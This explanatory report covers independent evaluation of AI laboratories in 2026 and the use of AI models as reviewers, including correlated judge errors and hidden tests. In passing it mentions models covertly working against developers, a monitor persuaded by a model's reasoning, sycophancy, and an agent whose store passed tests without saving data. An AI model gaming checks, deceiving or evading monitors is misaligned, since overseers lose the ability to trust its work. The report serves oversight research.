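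### Deming's case against relying on inspection

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, whose ideas on quality influenced Japanese carmakers, thought that companies relied too much on inspection. *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (apenwarr, 2026), a blog post by the chief executive of the software company Tailscale, retells his argument. The argument starts with a factory that adds a second inspection because the first misses some defects. In theory, two inspections that each catch 90% of defects cut the number of defects a hundredfold.

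When a second team of inspectors checks the first team's work, it may not look very hard, because the mistakes it finds could get members of the first team fired. The first team relies on the second to catch defects, and the workers who make the goods rely on both. Working carefully might take the workers 20% longer, whereas discarding the one item in ten that fails inspection wastes only 10% of the goods. Toyota removed the inspection phase and gave everyone a button to stop the production line. American carmakers installed the same buttons, but nobody pressed them for fear of being fired.

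The earlier inequality shows why removing the inspectors is not enough by itself. With no later stage to rely on, the team in the example gains only 0.72 from a check that costs 1. If it also loses no credit for stopping work, as Toyota intended, it gains 0.80. The gain exceeds the cost only if the company traces more than a quarter of escapes to the team. A car factory can often do that, because a badly fitted door comes from one place on the line. The sycophancy in the GPT‑4o update would have been much harder to trace to one team, because the update combined several changes.

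Removing a stage also lets through the faults it was catching. If a second team independently catches 80% of the faults that reach it, then without that team the producer must pass on only a fifth as many faults to keep the same number from escaping. The company loses nothing by removing a team that has stopped looking. A seeded test, which plants known faults for the team to find, can show which is the case, so the company should run one before deciding whether to remove the stage.

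The blogger warns against cutting reviews without replacing them, and thinks reviewers should work out how to make each type of comment unnecessary. This advice is useful for faults with a clear right answer. For example, a test machine could be set to start only after it has tried and failed to reach the internet, which would replace the check that Irregular and its customers left undone. It is much harder to see what could replace an expert who thinks a model's personality seems slightly off.

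The post's title comes from a rule of thumb that each layer of approval makes a process ten times slower. A 30-minute bug fix takes five hours with a colleague's review, and 50 hours if a team of architects must first approve a design. apenwarr admits the number has no theoretical basis. But almost all the extra time is spent waiting, and a company can avoid some of that wait by running blind checks in parallel.

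### The pledges of September 2026

An embedded evaluator works inside the laboratory but for an outside organisation. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that all frontier AI companies give such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wanted them to make sure that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether models are aligned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

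Six days later, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

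The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a separate deal with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

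On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for independence. They wanted evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and whose rewards don't depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition, unless its other business with Anthropic is too small to count as significant.

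### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On September 22, OpenAI published its own priorities for outside assessors, made up of four areas and seven principles. One principle was time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The newsletter thezvi and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the four assignments.

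| Assessor | What it will examine | What it receives | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope |
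| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

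The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes two of these types of work. A confirmatory assessment examines how the developer ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions, while a robustness assessment applies independent methods. Transluce is assigned mainly confirmatory work, though it may also use some of its own tools and evaluations. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run, so its work is closer to a robustness assessment.

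Goodfire's role looks more like a contractor's, as thezvi also notes. The newsletter cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a stake in good relations with it, although Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

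OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property or other non-public information. Transluce can disclose if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it gives the complete version to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take disputes to that committee. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because it lets an outside evaluator reach the board without relying on the people who want to launch.

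The most damaging restriction is that Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will test at least one of these models, but the public will read only about models that OpenAI has already released. The committee could still act on an unpublished finding, though nobody outside would know whether it had.

Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can also withhold material because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

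The rules on talking to staff are stricter. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish information from employee discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

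Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a planned test to save time. Apollo could look for the missing test in the records, or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. The rule reasonably aims to keep a passing remark by somebody who knows half the facts from becoming a published finding. But people rarely write down their shortcuts, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn about them.

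Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, METR had said that independent researchers should ideally have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed.

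Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had fired them, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise. If employees think they could be fired for talking to outside evaluators, they may say very little even in approved conversations.

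OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can seek statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said it was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

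These are reasonable points in defence of a pilot, but they don't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. The more serious gap, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was among the main tasks in Amodei's proposal. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a follow-up in early 2027, which may help because it would examine how evaluation results inform release decisions. Nothing in the published terms suggests that any assessor can hold a release, so their influence depends on what they can publish and whether the board committee listens.

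### Assurance levels, an accord and a law

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after taking very different amounts on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to make this visible:

- AAL‑1 is the peak of practice as they found it in January 2026. They recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Auditors rely fairly heavily on the company's information and can speak mainly about a particular system.
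- AAL‑2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the whole company. The authors recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL‑3 takes still fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL‑4, which is not yet feasible either, would allow auditors to rule out materially significant deception by the company.

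OpenAI's four agreements probably fall between AAL‑1 and AAL‑2. The assessors get more non-public material than most outside testers, but each studies a narrow subject and nobody examines the company as a whole. The four assessments don't add up to an AAL‑2 audit, because most of them wouldn't cover a fault in how OpenAI uses its test results.

The proposal also includes safeguards against auditors who want to please the company. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between laboratories and auditors would have to wait before taking on certain work. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for instance after a major change to the model.

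For now, companies can largely choose how much auditing they accept. On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. A company could choose a friendly auditor, agree on a narrow scope and still claim to have kept such a pledge.

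Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but does not require them. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. That should strengthen an auditor's position, because a company that rejects reasonable terms will still need an auditor. But requiring an audit doesn't make the auditor independent. Gujarat also required audits by law, and many auditors whom the plants chose and paid still wrote false reports.

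Government testers answer to superiors instead of customers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence, though it is not evidence that anyone changed a test result. Informal reporting is a particular problem because it may leave no record of who asked for a test, who saw the result first or who wanted it dropped.

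### Where separation stops helping

An outside evaluator who starts with the laboratory's summary is primed by it, even if she is contractually independent. Giving her raw material helps only if someone other than the laboratory selects it. Apollo, for example, will receive behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, but it also needs a random sample of cases the monitors did not flag.

Evaluators also need enough time to use the access they have. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

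An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other reasons to please AI companies. METR takes no funding from these companies or their executives, but it has disclosed that they give it access to unreleased models and free computing, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

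Most qualified evaluators will have ties to the laboratories, since the field has only a few dozen organisations. Excluding everyone with a friend at a laboratory would leave very few people to do the work. It is more practical to disclose the ties, keep people with close ties off the relevant assignment, and have someone without such ties re-check a sample.

Evaluators outside the laboratory also know less about its models, and short deadlines make this worse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, and it reduced the scope of its work. AEF‑1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.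 Four days would be short even for a team that already knew the model, and an outside team must spend some of that time learning to run it.

These limits are a reason to combine arrangements instead of looking for the most independent one. Suppose an internal team finds 80% of serious faults and the company acts on 70% of its findings, so the team stops 56% of the faults. An outside team knows less and finds only 50%, but the company acts on 95% of its findings because the team can publish them, so it stops 47.5%. The internal team does better alone despite being less independent, but together the two teams stop about 77% if their failures are unrelated. Those failures may well be related, since the executive who overrules the internal team may also decide what the outside team can see.

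## Using AI models as reviewers

A laboratory with thousands of transcripts and few reviewers can have AI agents do much of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did. It may also let a model run a whole stage of the review.

Using an AI model as the reviewer changes some of the terms in the earlier inequality. A model has no bonus or promotion to lose when it holds work back, and running it usually costs much less than staff time. It is also easy to keep blind, because a new session contains nothing about the earlier verdict unless somebody adds it. But the reviewing model may have learned from much of the same data as the model that produced the work, so the two may miss the same faults.

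The people who operate an AI reviewer still have deadlines, and they choose how strict it is. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models judge code written by AI agents. Each model reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones, and on average the models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code.

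Suppose 20 of 100 changes are wrong. A strict reviewer that rejects 60% of the wrong changes and 50% of the correct ones will reject 52 in total, 12 of them wrong. A lenient reviewer that rejects 15% and 5% will reject seven, three of them wrong. Both are poor at telling good work from bad, but a manager with a launch date will much prefer the lenient one. Pressure to move work forward can therefore still affect AI reviews through the choice of model, prompt or threshold.

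The test was hard because the agents had already submitted the incorrect code as finished, usually after running their own tests. But a second stage in a pipeline faces the same difficulty, since someone has already missed any fault that reaches it.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the agreement rate was 60%, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

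This measure is most relevant to a reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the one it received. Such a reviewer approves a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If it errs on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60% of those, it approves 30% of the wrong answers. If its mistakes were random, it would approve 17%. Kim and colleagues also found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

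Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91% instead, their similarity is the extra agreement divided by the most extra agreement possible, or 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. The full version of this measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

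All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they don't show what causes the similarity or how large it would be when a model reads a transcript.

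Measurements on 2026 models show the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), judges chose the better of two responses. The table gives results for 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of such judges. The open-weight models in this test, which anyone can download and run, were small. The fourth column estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information as the group, using the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), where n is the number of judges in the group.

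| Panel | Average accuracy | Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three leading models from three companies thus provided little more information than one. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of 8%, two of them are both wrong on about 5% of items instead of 0.6%, so the second repeats about 60% of the first one's errors. This is slightly worse than the "high" level of dependence in the nuclear handbook. Across all six frontier models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models, so choosing a model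 from another company made almost no difference.

The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. At the error rates in the table, such an open-weight judge would repeat about 45% of the frontier judge's errors, fewer than a second frontier judge would. But it would also wrongly dispute about a third of the frontier judge's correct decisions, so greater independence doesn't always make a panel more accurate. The panel of eleven did worse than the three leading models on RewardBench but better on a second dataset, about safety (71.3% against 68.0%).

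Other studies have mostly found strong correlations too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. An exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks and the weaker models averaged 0.90. Dependence evidently varies with the task and the metric, so a laboratory should measure it on its own material.

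### What a second model adds

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct test of reviewing, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that were generated by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. A fresh-session review by Claude and a review by GPT‑5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-session reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT‑5.4, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third company, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

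Claude found 56 errors and GPT‑5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The overlap formula used earlier for two blind checks gives an estimated total of 56 × 64 ÷ 35, or about 102 errors, which would leave about 17 undiscovered. The actual total was 150, so 65 remained.

Song's figures are provisional. He was the only author and could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output. He also matched findings to errors automatically, without a manual audit. Two other runs of the same Claude review found only 37 and 29 errors, and the mixed pair's result fell as low as 44.7% when other runs were used.

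Which model reviews which also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed code by GPT‑5.5, fixing 26 failing drafts and breaking 5 working ones. When GPT‑5.5 reviewed Claude's code, it fixed 3 and broke 13. GPT‑5.5 fixed 21 and broke 6 when it reviewed its own code, so self-review provided most of the benefit of Claude's review. The overall difference between the two cross-model arrangements was not statistically significant. Still, a laboratory should test a reviewer on work from the model it will review, and count the working drafts it breaks as well as the faults it fixes.

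### Evidence from outside the review

Even independent reviewers can approve bad work if they receive the same mistaken instructions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a program that saves data and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't save the data. The tests used predictable values, so the program could generate them again when asked.

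There were two things wrong with what a reviewer would have received. The written requirements did not say that the store must keep whatever its users put in, which Krentsel and colleagues call a *requirement gap*, a difference between the requirements and what people want. The test also assumed predictable data, which real users don't supply. They call this a *model gap*, a difference between the assumed environment and the real one. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not a language model.)

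A reviewer checks whether the work meets the requirements in the assumed environment. If the requirements leave something out, work that also leaves it out will pass. If the description of the environment is wrong, the tests will run under the wrong conditions. Additional reviewers with the same documents may find more faults in the work, but they provide no new evidence about whether the documents are right. Even a formal proof would only establish that the program meets the requirements under the stated assumptions. Similarly, a reviewer who accepted the statement that Irregular's network was sealed had no reason to object to the tests.

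An experienced engineer would probably reject a store that stores nothing, whatever the requirements said, and a capable model might too. This is a good reason to ask reviewers how work could meet the requirements and still be useless. But general knowledge can only raise a suspicion. To confirm it, somebody has to ask the users what they want or test whether the network is sealed. Such gaps are also less likely in narrow tasks. For example, the requirements for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can cover every possible input.

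Krentsel and colleagues want this evidence to come from the people affected and from actual use. They suggest withholding some test inputs until the end, then copying real traffic to the new system without affecting users, and finally releasing it to a small group with a tested way to withdraw it. A laboratory can't safely test for every danger this way, since a model that might help with a biological weapon shouldn't be released even to a small group of the public. For such risks, the outside evidence has to come from experts and contained experiments.

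Cuadron and Gupta measured how much a small amount of outside evidence helps coding agents. They gave agents sequences of 20 coding requests, each building on the code left by the previous ones. Without outside evidence, the agents completed 51% of the sequences. Completion rose to 59% when agents whose code failed hidden tests received one message saying that verification had failed and one chance to repair the code. But the repairs also increased the share of sequences in which a previously working feature broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

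### The person who reads after the model

Many pipelines put a person after the AI reviewer and rely on that person to catch what it misses. There seems to be little direct evidence on how people respond to approvals from current AI reviewers. The closest experiment is the one in which people who inspected circuit boards after a reliable robot missed more of the robot's errors. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. This association is self-reported, so it can't show that confidence caused the lower effort.

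How much an approval should reassure her depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose 5% of changes are wrong, and the lenient reviewer above rejects 15% of wrong changes and 5% of correct ones. Of the changes it approves, 4.5% are wrong. If the person believes that the reviewer catches 80% of wrong changes, she will think only about 1% are wrong. Her estimated benefit from checking will then fall by almost four-fifths, when it should fall by about a tenth. Managers should therefore tell people the AI reviewer's measured miss rate on seeded faults, because the fluency of its comments is a poor guide to how many faults it misses.

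Checking can also take much longer than producing the work. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term *verification debt* for checks that are still undone when somebody relies on the work. Their example is OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, some of which it later revised or withdrew. Software can confirm that a proof follows from a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to decide whether the statement expresses the intended problem. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest that before each important decision, an accountable person should either complete the remaining checks or explicitly accept the debt.

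Rejections are often quicker to check than approvals. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a code change included a reproduction, such as an input and the resulting output. A person can run that input in minutes. No single command can show that a fault is absent, so an approval can't be checked this way. If people's time is short, they should spend most of it on a sample of approvals. They should read the comments as well as the verdicts, because some reviews described a defect but still approved the change.

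The reviewer's verdict must also affect whether the work goes ahead. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from a gate, which stops the work. A laboratory can test which one it has by submitting a harmless change that the reviewer is certain to reject and seeing whether the change gets through.

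### What each choice costs

| Choice | What it helps with | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A model from a different family | Some faults that the first model tends to miss | More false alarms, and either a second supplier or a weaker model |
| Raw evidence instead of the producer's explanation | Mistaken reasoning that sounds convincing | More material to process, and lost context |
| Tests that the producer hasn't seen | Work fitted to the known tests | Expert time to write tests, and replacements once they leak |
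| People reading a random sample | Faults that all the models miss | Staff hours, and few faults in each sample |

For an AI laboratory, a model from a different family is usually a competitor's. The laboratory must then either send confidential transcripts to a competitor or run an open-weight model, which may be weaker, on its own machines. A reviewer's unfamiliarity with the producing model can also cause false alarms. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and most of these were claims that real features or tools of the producing model did not exist.

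Withholding the producer's explanation helps avoid priming the reviewer. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be persuaded by it. The reviewer should still receive the requirements. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without them, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself. Song found that two weaker reviewers did slightly better without the requirements, but he did not test whether the differences were significant. Many of the errors he planted, such as factual mistakes and contradictions, were also visible without the requirements.

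Hidden tests lose value when the producer learns what is in them. For two of Cuadron and Gupta's models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of a message that didn't name them, but the agent then knew which tests to satisfy. A laboratory can name failures from one set of tests during development and keep a second set hidden for the release decision. The outside check doesn't have to be perfect. Wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions reduced completion by at most 2 percentage points, though wrongly rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain.

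Samples for human review need planning because faults are rare. Jarmak gives an example in which 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 will contain about two defects, so a single miss by the AI reviewer changes its measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. At 15 minutes an item, those 100 items take 25 hours to read. Adding 40 items with seeded faults takes another ten hours but gives a much steadier estimate of how many known faults the AI reviewer catches. The random items are still needed to find faults that nobody thought to plant.
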